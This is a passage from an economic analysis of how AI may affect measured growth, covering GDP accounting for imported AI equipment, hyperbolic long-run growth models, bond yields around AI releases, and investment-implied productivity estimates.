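An investment boom that relies heavily on imported AI equipment can also make TFP look weak before the equipment is in full use. When an American company imports a $100,000 server, investment rises by $100,000, and national accountants subtract the same amount as an import because GDP includes only domestic production. GDP stays the same, but the server adds to the US capital stock, so capital input grows. In the previous section's example, a growing stock of AI servers contributed 0.21 points to output growth. If output did not respond while the servers were being installed, measured TFP growth would fall by the same 0.21 points.

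American companies also design many of the chips inside these servers. Suppose a US designer pays a factory in Taiwan $10,000 to make a set of chips and sells them to a Taiwanese server maker for $30,000. The $20,000 margin belongs in US GDP as an export, even though the chips never pass through the United States. If a US company then imports the finished server for $40,000, the accounts should show $40,000 of investment, $40,000 of imports and $20,000 of exports. If statisticians miss the export, they understate GDP by $20,000. This income can be hard to trace when a multinational records it in a foreign subsidiary.

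Price indexes can add an error in the opposite direction. Suppose a country imports $300 billion of AI equipment, and the price index for investment falls 10 percent while the index for imports falls 5 percent. Adjusted for prices, investment is about $333 billion and imports are about $316 billion. The difference of nearly $18 billion is counted in real GDP, although nobody in the country produced it. In an economy the size of the United States, that is about 0.06 percent of GDP.

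### The price of AI services

Statisticians also need a price index for AI services, and the result depends on the unit they choose. Providers often charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. For example, the price per token might fall between two years, while a newer model uses ten times as many tokens on each task and succeeds 90 percent of the time instead of 50 percent.

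| Unit | Year 1 | Year 2 | Price change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly subscription | $20 | $20 | 0% |
| Million tokens | $10 | $2 | −80% |
| Attempted task | 2.0 cents | 4.0 cents | +100% |
| Completed task | 4.0 cents | 4.4 cents | +11% |

If customers spend the same amount in both years, real output is unchanged when spending is deflated by the subscription price, five times as large when it is deflated by the token price, and half as large when it is deflated by the price per attempt. Completed tasks are the most sensible unit of the four, but counting them misses the value of harder tasks that the older model could never complete. It also requires data on success rates that ordinary price surveys do not collect.

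The effect on GDP depends on who buys the services. Suppose they are worth 0.5 percent of GDP and firms buy three quarters of them as inputs. Errors in measuring that part cancel out in GDP. If the true price halves every year but the official index stays flat, the statistics understate annual growth by about 0.09 percentage points. If the industry were ten times as large relative to GDP, with the same mix of customers, they would understate it by nearly 0.9 points.

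## Growth over centuries and millennia

Estimates of output before 1800 are much less certain than modern data, because hardly anyone measured output then. Yet growth has clearly accelerated over the very long run. Roodman notes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while humanity's earliest doublings may have taken thousands of years each. Several researchers have fitted curves to estimates of population and output since prehistory to test whether the acceleration follows a regular pattern. Many of these curves reach infinity this century when extended.

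### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined two old ideas. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it, so if everyone is equally likely to invent something, a world with twice as many people improves its technology twice as fast. The other idea comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows until the food supply can support no more. Better technology then leads to more people, not richer ones. In symbols:

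growth rate of technology = g × population

growth rate of population = growth rate of technology ÷ (1 − α)

Here g is research productivity per person, and α is the percentage by which output rises when labor increases by 1 percent on the same land. The equations imply that the population's growth rate is proportional to its size. If the rate of technological improvement did not depend on population, the population's growth rate would not depend on its size either.

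Kremer tested this with estimates of world population from 1 million BC to 1990, which gave him 37 periods. His main regression found

yearly growth in percent = 0.524 × population in billions − 0.002

The slope has a standard error of only 0.026, and the constant is close to zero, as the theory requires.

### Why the curve reaches infinity

If the growth rate of y is proportional to y, then

dy/dt = ay²

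Dividing by y² and integrating gives

1/y(0) − 1/y(t) = at

which rearranges to

y(t) = y(0) ÷ [1 − a × y(0) × t]

The denominator reaches zero when t equals 1 ÷ [a × y(0)], which is one divided by the initial growth rate, and y is infinite at that date. Economists call this hyperbolic growth because the curve is a hyperbola.

In Kremer's regression, a is 0.00524 per billion people per year. Starting with the 3.0 billion people of 1960, population would initially grow at 1.58 percent a year and become infinite after 63 years, in 2023. Each doubling takes half the remaining time, so population would reach 6 billion in 1992, 12 billion in 2007 and 24 billion in 2015. The world reached 6 billion in 1999 and has never come near 12 billion. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve and predicted an infinite population on Friday, November 13, 2026, which Kremer presumed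 was a joke.

As in Kendiukhov's model of self-improving AI, the growth rate doesn't have to be exactly proportional to size for this to happen. If the growth rate is proportional to y to the power B, y reaches infinity for any B above zero, after a time equal to 1 ÷ (B × initial growth rate).

The table compares Kremer's population figures with the path his equation implies, restarting from the actual population in each period.

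| Period | Population at start, millions | Actual growth, percent a year | Growth implied by the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–4000 BC | 4 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| 4000 BC–AD 1 | 7 | 0.080 | 0.004 |
| AD 1–1500 | 170 | 0.061 | Infinite population in the 1120s |
| 1500–1750 | 425 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 1750–1900 | 720 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 1900–60 | 1,625 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 1960–80 | 3,019 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1980–90 | 4,450 | 1.8 | 2.7 |

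The equation fits the data well from 1750 to 1980 and poorly before 1500. The regression hardly penalizes the early misses because an error of 0.08 percentage points is tiny next to modern growth rates, and because Kremer restarted from the actual population at shorter intervals, which gave errors little time to build up. Plagues and wars explain part of the medieval shortfall, but not why ancient growth was so much faster than the equation implies. A lower value of B fits the ancient figures better. Between 5000 BC and 1960, population rose about 600-fold and its growth rate about 60-fold, whereas a B of one requires both to rise by the same factor.

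### Phases of steady growth

The economist Robin Hanson (2000) modeled the same history of world output as a sum of exponential curves, each with its own constant growth rate, instead of a hyperbola. In his model, a fast-growing part of the economy starts out too small to notice and eventually dominates.

Suppose 99 percent of an economy grows 0.1 percent a year and the other 1 percent grows 3 percent a year. Total growth is 0.13 percent at first, 0.55 percent after 100 years, 2.3 percent after 200 and just under 3 percent after 300. For two centuries this looks like hyperbolic growth, but then the growth rate levels off at 3 percent until a faster-growing sector emerges. Hanson's phases correspond to the spread of toolmaking, farming and industry. He extrapolated from their timing and speed to a possible fourth phase, in which output would double within days or weeks.

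Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, kept the single accelerating curve and applied it to population, world output and stock market indices. They estimated when each curve breaks down. A simple fit to population since AD 0 gave 2078, and fits to two American stock indices gave 2067 and 2068. When they added oscillations that speed up as the date approaches, they estimated 2052, give or take 10 years.

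The narrower range depends on the oscillations being real. Johansen and Sornette conceded that the simpler fits barely constrain the date, since curves ending in 2030, 2040 and 2050 all captured the acceleration in population. They knew that population growth had peaked at about 2.1 percent a year around 1970, and interpreted the slowdown as a sign that the transition to a new regime had already begun. Under that interpretation, both faster and slower growth support the theory, which makes it hard to refute.

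### Roodman's model with random shocks

David Roodman, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, wanted a model that treats chance consistently. In Kremer's regression, a shock is an error added to one period's growth. In reality, an epidemic that delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years also delays everything that depends on the wheel. Roodman's model is, informally,

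growth rate of output = s × (output)ᴮ + δ + random shock

where s reflects how much output people reinvest, and δ is depreciation. Shocks arrive continuously and change the level from which all later growth starts. The model therefore produces a probability distribution for output at every date, which can be compared with what happened. In Roodman's simulations, estimates of B from Kremer's method varied almost three times as much as estimates from the new one.

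Using world output since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In the median simulation, output becomes infinite in 2047. With other choices of data, the median falls between 2041 and 2060. If the model is correct, the probability that no explosion ever happens is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

The model's record since the mid-twentieth century suggests otherwise. From 1960 on, each observation of output falls lower in its predicted range than the one before. Leaving out shocks and depreciation, the formula for the date of infinity with a B of 0.55 puts the explosion 28 years after 2019 only if output was growing about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. Output actually grew about 3.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2019, which would put the date near 2069.

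The predicted date has also moved later. When Roodman used only data up to 2000, the median was 2031, and adding 19 more years of data pushed it 16 years later. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* argued that the model overlooks a tendency for slow periods to persist, and estimated that including it would delay the predicted explosion by at least another 20 to 40 years.

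The model does even worse with output per person, the measure closest to productivity. In the median simulation for that series, the explosion comes before 6600 BC. The model therefore fits total output well in large part because of population growth, which accounted for most output growth until the last few centuries.

Roodman does not expect infinite output, because energy and materials are limited. In one of his simulations, growth uses up natural resources and ends in collapse. He reads the result as evidence that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

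### Where the early figures come from

Most of Kremer's figures before 1900 come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Their estimates before 1500 are little more than guesses for most countries. They often inferred a region's population from their view of its economy, so the figures are poor evidence on how the economy and population affected each other. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel traced Kremer's numbers for 10,000 BC to 400 BC back to a single source.

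Other datasets give similar results. Kremer found a positive slope in three of them, and global estimates rarely differ by more than 30 percent. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because, as Roodman explains, authors have copied and adjusted one another's figures for decades. A database that climate researchers use gives an uncertainty of 100 percent for 10,000 BC, 75 percent for AD 1 and 25 percent for 1700.

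A 75 percent error in a single population estimate can reverse the conclusion about whether growth sped up. Kremer puts world population in AD 1 at 170 million. If the true figure was 75 percent lower, population growth more than tripled, from 0.045 percent a year between 4000 BC and AD 1 to 0.154 percent a year between AD 1 and 1500. If it was 75 percent higher, growth fell from 0.094 to 0.024 percent a year over the same periods.

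Kremer anticipated part of this criticism. If a population estimate is too low by chance, growth in the next period looks too fast, so a small population appears to go with rapid growth. Such random errors hide the pattern he was looking for. But errors that come from an author's beliefs about economic history are not random and could bias the result in either direction.

Output estimates need a further assumption, because nobody recorded average incomes in the ancient world. DeLong (1998) noticed that between about 1850 and 1950, population grew faster when income per person was higher. He applied this relationship to earlier population figures to estimate incomes back to 1 million BC. Faster population growth therefore raises estimated income, which builds a link between growth and the level of output into the data. Hanson used his series, as did Johansen and Sornette.

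Roodman rejected that method, but his own series also relies on assumptions. He set income at $400 a year per person in 10,000 BC and earlier, and filled gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. As a result, his series shows income per person falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death made surviving Europeans richer. Making the ancient output figures much larger or smaller shifts his date for the explosion only to 2043 or 2050. This tests the effect of errors that all run in the same direction, but not of errors that change the shape of the curve.

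### One trend or one revolution

Garfinkel accepts that growth increased around the Industrial Revolution but disputes that this continued a trend thousands of years old. He considers a one-time transition at least as consistent with the evidence. In the comments on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, he reported a regression on population data up to 1700 that gave a range for B of about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, the value for constant exponential growth, but excludes Kremer's value of one and ends just below Roodman's 0.55. He also suggested that part of the population surge after 1500 came from a one-time event, the arrival of American crops such as maize and potatoes in the Old World.

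Roodman replied that any B above zero leads to infinity, so rejecting a B of one doesn't rule that out. He agreed that growth may accelerate in bursts. When he fitted his model to data ending in 1700, it gave only about a one in ten chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it actually was. But he pointed out that past bursts don't imply that there will be no more, and that Hanson's reading also predicts much faster growth.

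Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued from the total amount of growth that growth must have sped up at some point. If output grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have raised it about 13,000-fold. Even very bad data are enough to rule that out.

Christiano's argument is sound, but the speedup could have ended early. In Kremer's figures, growth was much faster after 4000 BC than before, then slightly slower in AD 1–1500 than in the preceding 4,000 years. That fits a burst from the spread of farming, followed by a long period without acceleration, at least as well as it fits a hyperbola. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* defends accelerating growth as a reasonable reading of the past but calls the fit ambiguous. There is strong evidence that growth accelerated over the whole 12,000 years, but only weak evidence that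 it followed a smooth law.

### How falling fertility broke the loop

Whatever pattern held before, population growth stopped rising in the twentieth century. The average number of births per woman worldwide fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in 2015–20, according to figures that Roodman cites. The hyperbolic models depend on a loop in which more people produce more ideas, ideas raise output, and output supports more people, and the fall in births broke the last step.

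Kremer had allowed for a slowdown in population growth in a fuller version of his model. At low incomes, extra income lets more children survive. At higher incomes, parents have fewer children, partly because their time is worth more and education matters more. While technology improves slowly, population keeps up with it and incomes stay low. Once technology improves faster than population can grow, incomes rise, and eventually birth rates fall. In this account, the earlier acceleration caused the slowdown, which was not a random interruption, so there is no reason to expect population growth to return to the old curve.

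The effect on technology depends on how much harder new ideas become to find. In Kremer's illustration, based on population growth of 1 percent a year and TFP growth of 2 percent, technology grows twice as fast as population in the long run. If population growth fell to half a percent, technology would eventually grow 1 percent a year, and with a constant population it would stop growing.

AI could restore the loop if it did the work of researchers. A commenter on the essay *1960 the year the singularity was cancelled* pointed out that AI systems can copy themselves, so population would no longer be the main constraint on growth.

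How much faster technology would improve is uncertain. If the combined research effort of people and machines grew 10 percent a year, Kremer's illustration implies that technology would eventually grow 20 percent a year. Estimates from a 2020 study of US data by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which Roodman cites, imply that research effort has to grow about three times as fast as technology, so technology would grow only about 3 percent a year. Thousands of years of population data don't help much in choosing between these figures, because no past society could build machines that do research.

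The historical curves also contain no information about when AI might reach that point. Roodman derived his date of 2047 from output figures ending in 2019, so it is not an AI forecast, although he considers AI the most plausible cause of another acceleration.

### How much a few observations can show

Kremer's regression misses in the same direction for several periods in a row, with a correlation of roughly 0.45 between one error and the next. By a common rule of thumb, his 37 periods therefore contain about as much information as 14 independent observations. The largest populations and growth rates also all come from the last few centuries.

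Kremer compared regions that rising seas had cut off from each other around 10,000 BC and that then developed separately. If more people produce more ideas, larger regions should have developed faster because they could support more people. In 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by land area. The probability of the two orders matching by chance is 1 in 24.

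This test doesn't rely on comparing uncertain estimates from one century to the next, but it covers only four regions, and larger land masses may also have had denser populations because they offered more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. Kremer's simple model fits the order of the regions' population densities better than the sizes of the differences. It reproduces the Old World's density in 1500 only if population growth rises 3.35 percentage points for each additional billion people, more than six times the slope in his main regression. It also predicts too low a density for the Americas.

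If past growth came in a series of bursts, the sample is even smaller. Christiano suggests measuring the time between accelerations in doublings of output instead of years, since change happens faster in a faster-growing economy. In Roodman's series, output doubled between 15 and 16 times from 10,000 BC to 2019. Counting the agricultural and industrial revolutions as two accelerations gives about one every eight doublings. At the 2000–19 growth rate, the average wait would be about 150 years. But if accelerations occur at random, two events are compatible with an average wait of 40 to 1,200 years.

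## Interest rates and investment as forecasts of growth

Historical growth curves contain no information about AI, and productivity statistics record an acceleration only after it has begun. Bond prices and investment plans depend on what people expect, so they could change years earlier. Someone who buys a 30-year bond in 2026 has to think about how much they will need the money in 2056, and a company that builds a data center is counting on sales it hasn't made yet. Economists have used both kinds of decision to infer how much growth investors expect from AI.

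### From expected growth to interest rates

People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then. If most people expect this, borrowers have to offer more interest to attract savings.

A dollar saved today becomes 1 + r dollars next year, where r is the real interest rate, the rate after inflation. If consumption grows at rate g in the meantime, the standard model divides the value of each extra dollar by (1 + g)ᶿ, where θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. Impatience, or time preference, divides it by another 1 + ρ. People are content with the amount they save when the interest exactly makes up for both:

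1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)ᶿ

θ equals one divided by the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS), which measures how readily people move consumption from one year to another when the interest rate changes. For small rates, the equation is approximately

r = time preference + (1/EIS) × expected consumption growth

With a rate of time preference of 1 percent, an EIS of one and growth of 2 percent, the interest rate is 3 percent. If investors see a 10 percent chance that growth will be 20 percent rather than 2, expected growth rises to 3.8 percent and the interest rate to 4.8 percent. With an EIS of 0.5, the interest rate would rise by 3.6 percentage points instead of 1.8.

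This calculation puts average growth into the formula, which is a serious simplification for long-term bonds. After 30 years of 20 percent growth, people would be 237 times as rich, and a bond's payment would be worth almost nothing to them. Nearly all of the bond's value therefore comes from the scenario with ordinary growth. A 10 percent chance of explosive growth lowers the bond's price by about 10 percent, which raises its yield over 30 years by less than 0.4 percentage points. The table compares the simple formula with bonds priced across both scenarios. It assumes an EIS of one and that 20 percent growth, if it happens, starts at once and lasts for the life of the bond.

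| Chance of 20 percent growth | Simple formula | 10-year yield | 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 4.8% | 3.9% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 12.0% | 8.4% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 19.2% | 17.1% | 11.0% |

Expecting a catastrophe also raises interest rates. Savings are useless to people who don't survive to spend them, so each 1 percent annual chance of human extinction adds about one percentage point to the interest rate. A high rate could therefore mean that people expect either enormous wealth or disaster. In Nordhaus's draft, returns fall as growth accelerates, but his equations imply that they rise.

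### Evidence from other countries

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, used this reasoning to forecast the arrival of transformative AI. Their method works only if real interest rates rise with expected growth, and several earlier studies had found a weak or negative relationship. Those studies used short-term rates, which depend heavily on central banks, or cruder ways of removing inflation. Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds, whose yields are already real, and surveys of expectations. Across countries, they found that higher medium-term real rates went with higher expected growth and higher actual growth.

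The slope of that relationship estimates 1/EIS. A slope of one would mean that an extra percentage point of expected growth goes with an extra point of interest. But national growth forecasts usually differ by only a few points, so applying the slope to 20 percent growth means extrapolating far beyond the data. The table shows why we also cannot multiply the slope by a small chance of explosive growth.

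When Chow and colleagues first published the argument online in 2023, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or financial markets were radically underestimating how soon it would come. The first conclusion needs qualifying because low yields, though inconsistent with investors being nearly certain of a growth explosion, are compatible with investors seeing a 10 percent chance of one.

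There is also a theoretical objection. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points out that economic growth brings new goods as well as more of today's goods. If it only brought more of today's goods, an extra dollar would quickly become less valuable to people as they got richer. But someone who expects to be able to buy a treatment that adds ten healthy years to their life may save more, even if they also expect to be much richer.

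### Real yields in 2026

Real yields are no longer low. On November 23, 2026, US Treasury inflation-protected securities (TIPS) yielded 2.58 percent for five years, 2.78 percent for ten and 3.19 percent for thirty (*US-Anleihen*, 2026). The ten-year yield had risen about one percentage point in a year but was still well below its record of 4.41 percent in January 2000. At an auction on November 19, ten-year TIPS sold at a yield of 2.903 percent, up from 2.438 percent in July and the highest auction result since 2002 (*US-Inflationsanleihen*, 2026). The Stanford Digital Economy Lab had rated the ten-year real rate as mild evidence of transformation at the start of July, before the increase between those auctions.

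In the table, a 10 percent chance of 20 percent growth would add roughly one percentage point to a ten-year yield. But a rise of that size also has several ordinary explanations.

Central banks can move real yields a long way. According to *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction* (Richter, 2026), the Federal Reserve bought a large part of the small TIPS market during the pandemic, which pushed the 30-year real yield down to −0.6 percent at the end of 2021. The yield rose sharply once the Fed began to reduce its purchases. The very low yields of 2021 and the size of the increase since then are therefore poor measures of expected growth. In November 2026, investors also thought the Fed would almost certainly raise its policy rate in December.

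Government borrowing is another cause. Mint's *Inflation isn’t causing the bond selloff. Blame this instead* (2026) attributed the rise in real yields to a public debt of $40 trillion, heavy sales of new long-term bonds, and a growing share of private buyers, who are more sensitive to price than central banks. These buyers want an extra return, called the term premium, for the risk of holding long-term bonds. Mint put it at 0.73 percentage points for ten-year bonds at the end of August.

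AI may also be raising yields through borrowing. US companies issued nearly $1.7 trillion of debt in the first eight months of 2026, 27 percent more than a year earlier, and some of that money pays for data centers. The extra borrowing increases competition for savings, which raises yields whether or not the data centers turn out to be useful. An increase from this source reflects the borrowers' optimism, so it isn't separate evidence that bond investors share it.

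Even if expected growth explained the whole level of yields, the implied growth would be far from explosive. The ten-year and 30-year yields together imply a real rate of about 3.4 percent a year between 2036 and 2056. With an EIS of one and time preference of 1 percent, the simple formula gives expected growth of 2.4 percent a year.

### Bond yields around AI releases

One way to separate AI's effect on yields from these other influences is to look at how yields change when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) does this for 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major AI model. If the releases made investors expect faster growth, the standard model implies that yields should have risen.

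Interest rates fell around the releases of AI models. The average decline exceeded 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. It began 10 to 15 trading days before a release and lasted for about six weeks afterwards. An early decline is plausible because outside experts sometimes test models before the public can use them.

Other news also moves bonds, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates from the same years. For a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, the random dates rarely produced declines as large as the real ones (p = 0.04, corrected for testing many bonds at once). With 30 days on each side, the result was not significant (p = 0.13). A second test, which kept the release dates but shifted the bond data in time, gave p-values of 0.08 and 0.15.

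They then divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. For 17 of the releases, the typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the release date, and for the other 13 it moved later. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 that looked like good news for AI progress (p = 0.007 for the shorter window). This makes coincidence less likely, but the sample is small, and more than half of the releases were in 2025, so their windows overlap heavily.

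In the simplest model, solving the interest-rate equation for growth with 1/EIS set at 2 implies that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Alternatively, it lowered the annual probability of an extreme outcome, either extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the first figure adds up to 1.47 points, which would eliminate most of ordinary growth. It is hard to believe that investors drew this conclusion from good news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi also consider the model's assumptions implausible and discuss alternatives.

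The most important alternative is that AI's gains may go to few people. Caleb Maresca of New York University modeled an economy in which the households that buy safe bonds do not profit from AI. These households save more because they expect to lose income as machines replace their labor. In his baseline, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). A related theory assumes that the gains go to rich households, which save most of any extra income.

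An earlier model by the same economist produces the opposite result. In Maresca (2025), *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, the households that are richest when AI arrives will control the most automated labor, so everyone competes for wealth beforehand. One-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without that competition. An economist who doesn't know how AI's gains will be divided therefore can't predict even whether interest rates will rise or fall.

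Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, proposed a third explanation for the falling yields. Good news about AI could make Treasury bonds safer, because faster growth would make the US government's debt easier to repay. But Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the cost of insuring against a US default. They also found no consistent movement in the S&P 500 or in the share price of Nvidia, which makes AI chips. This is some evidence against explanations in which AI news makes shareholders richer, although investors may have bought the shares earlier or hold their AI wealth in private companies.

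The type of model may also matter. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which only their developers can run or rent out, and rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. This would fit the distributional explanation if open models spread the gains more widely. Because the two effects are opposite, yields could also barely change over a period with both kinds of release, even if investors were paying close attention.

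These results are evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, but much weaker evidence about how much growth they expect. Yields fell around AI releases but rose over the longer period, so the news in those releases does not explain the high yields of 2026.

### Working backward from AI spending

Companies that build data centers reveal their expectations more directly. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) put the total at $755 billion for 2026 and $1,090 billion for 2027. They asked how productive AI would have to be to justify this spending.

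In the model, a company keeps adding capital until the last dollar earns just enough to cover its depreciation and the return investors require. AI equipment loses 25 percent of its value a year and investors require 15 percent, so each dollar of equipment has to earn 40 cents a year. If productivity rises by a factor of x, the company can use x times as much capital before earnings on the last dollar fall to 40 cents. The increase in capital therefore indicates the increase in productivity.

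The $155 billion of 2022 would maintain a capital stock of $620 billion at 25 percent depreciation. Investment in 2024–27 totals $2,452 billion. It has to replace worn-out equipment in the first year, enlarge the stock by a factor of x, and maintain the larger stock for three more years:

2,452 = 620 × [0.25 + (x − 1) + 3 × 0.25x]

This gives x = 2.69. The AI sector's output would eventually rise by the same factor. Before companies adjusted their capital, output would rise 93 percent, the same as the sector's TFP.

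This answer doesn't depend on the required return being 15 percent, only on its staying the same before and after the change. If enthusiasm for AI lowered it from 15 to 10 percent, companies would want about 22 percent more capital with no change in productivity, and x would fall to about 2.2. The calculation also assumes that the last dollar invested earns only the required return. Companies that expected it to earn more would have to be counting on a larger productivity gain. If spending in 2027 stayed at its 2026 level instead of following the forecast, x would still be about 2.4.

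Wachter and Wachter then added a 50 percent chance of another productivity boom of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030.

| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | AI's addition to GDP by 2030 | Average per year, 2024–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5.4% | 0.8 points |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.7% | 2.8 points |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58.2% | 8.3 points |

Only the moderate scenario comes from the investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50 percent probability because it represents the greatest uncertainty, so the two larger scenarios are assumptions about the future. Growth in the scenario they call a singularity is still well below the 20 percent a year that Nordhaus uses to define one.

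For the years after 2030, they used stock prices to infer a 4 percent annual chance of another boom. They assumed that investors wanted an 8 percent return. Dividends were about 1 percent of share prices, so the other 7 percent had to come from dividend growth. This method attributes to AI all the dividend growth investors expect from the whole stock market. The 7 percent is also probably too high an estimate of economic growth, because companies buy back their own shares, which makes dividends per share grow faster than total profits.

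The model helps explain how high expectations for AI could coexist with moderate interest rates. Long-run growth averages about 7 percent once AI dominates the economy, yet the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point when investors are fairly averse to risk. The rate rises so little because the growth comes in rare bursts that may not happen, and people value safe bonds as protection in case the bursts don't come.

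### Why the answer exceeds task-based estimates

Wachter and Wachter cite Daron Acemoglu's task-based estimate that AI will raise TFP by about 0.7 percent over ten years. Their own moderate scenario adds 5.4 percent to GDP by 2030, nearly eight times as much. Part of the gap arises because extra capital raises GDP but not TFP. The AI sector produced about 3 percent of output before the boom, so a 93 percent increase in its TFP adds about 2.9 percent to national TFP, which is still about four times Acemoglu's estimate.

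The rest of the gap comes mainly from the difference in method. Task-based estimates start from today's tasks and the savings observed so far, so they leave out products that don't exist yet and abilities AI hasn't yet gained. The investment method includes these because companies that build data centers are paying for them, but it relies on executives' beliefs about what customers will buy. It also compares these companies' worldwide spending with US GDP alone, although some of the benefits will go to users abroad.

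Executives can misjudge future demand. At the peak in the late 1990s, telecommunications companies invested about 1.5 percent of US GDP a year, much of it in fiber-optic cable, but demand for the cable did not appear in time. AI spending is on course for 2.4 percent in 2026. An economist using the same method in 1999 would have inferred a large productivity boom in telecommunications, but the spending ended in a bust.

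Competition can also lead to overinvestment even when every company is rational. If five companies each spend as though they will win most of the market, their total spending exceeds what the market can support. Wachter and Wachter respond by repeating the calculation for each company separately, as if it were the only survivor. The implied productivity gain ranges from a factor of 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. Each company's plans therefore require a large gain, but that gain may not occur. If some companies fail, the surviving capital will add less to GDP than in the scenarios.

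A bust wouldn't prove that the technology was unimportant either. US railroad track grew from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916, and owners later abandoned more than 60 percent of it. Income per person still rose 2.8-fold between 1850 and 1910. But the tracks lasted for decades, so they could remain useful after their first owners went bankrupt, whereas AI servers have to earn back their cost within a few years.

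That makes the forecast relatively quick to check. By the end of 2027, the model's AI sector has about $1.7 trillion of capital. To earn 40 cents a year on each dollar of capital, the sector would have to make roughly $670 billion a year after paying for staff and electricity.

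## How much the tests say about transformative AI

A test result is evidence about transformative AI only to the extent that it is more likely if such AI is coming than if it is not. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if the claim is true ÷ probability of the result if it is false)

### What a quiet result rules out

Suppose someone sees a 20 percent chance (odds of 0.25) that AI will transform the economy within ten years, and a growth test then finds no acceleration. If that result has a probability of 0.8 when a transformation is coming and 0.95 when it isn't, the odds fall to 0.21 and the probability to about 17 percent. Now suppose the same person sees a 20 percent chance of a transformation within two years. Growth should already be rising if a transformation were that close, so finding no acceleration might have a probability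 of only 0.2, and the estimate falls to 5 percent.

The 0.8 in the first case can be derived from the 0.2 in the second. If a transformation within ten years is equally likely to come in any of them, and the test responds only in the last two years beforehand, the probability of a quiet result is 0.2 for a transformation in the first two years and 0.95 for one in the other eight, which averages 0.8 over the ten years. The quiet result lowers the chance of a transformation in the next two years from 4 percent to 0.9 percent and slightly raises the chance of one in the following eight, from 16 percent to 16.5 percent. If the test responded five years ahead instead of two, a quiet result would lower the chance of a transformation within ten years from 20 percent to 13 percent.

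Running more tests of the same kind adds less evidence than it seems to. If the Stanford tracker's twelve indicators were independent and none showed acceleration, applying the first ratio twelve times would lower the probability from 20 percent to 3 percent. But the indicators can share a cause. If AI has not yet spread to most workplaces, that alone will keep all the growth indicators from showing acceleration.

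Readers of Nordhaus's work have drawn very different conclusions from it. In the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50 percent based on economic arguments of this type, while another thought Nordhaus would probably not go above 10 percent. Moving from 50 percent to 10 would require results that are nine times as likely without a singularity this century as with one. Growth data that show no acceleration can't support a ratio that large, because a singularity in 2080 would probably not have affected US productivity in 2000–14.

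### How much warning output would give

How much we can learn about transformative AI from a test that finds no acceleration therefore depends on how early AI would raise growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which AI does some of the research and some of the production. Two feedback loops drive growth in the model. First, progress in one research field helps the others, as when better AI software helps engineers design chips and better chips run more AI. Second, higher output pays for more research and computing power. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

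The condition depends on labor's current share of income, how quickly returns to research diminish in each field, and the share of tasks that AI has automated. In a column on the same model, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 13 percent of tasks in every sector would be enough to meet it. Automating a task in hardware research moves the economy about ten times as far toward the threshold as automating one in the production of final goods, because returns to hardware research have diminished much more slowly than in other fields. In one simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere, and output becomes infinite within six years.

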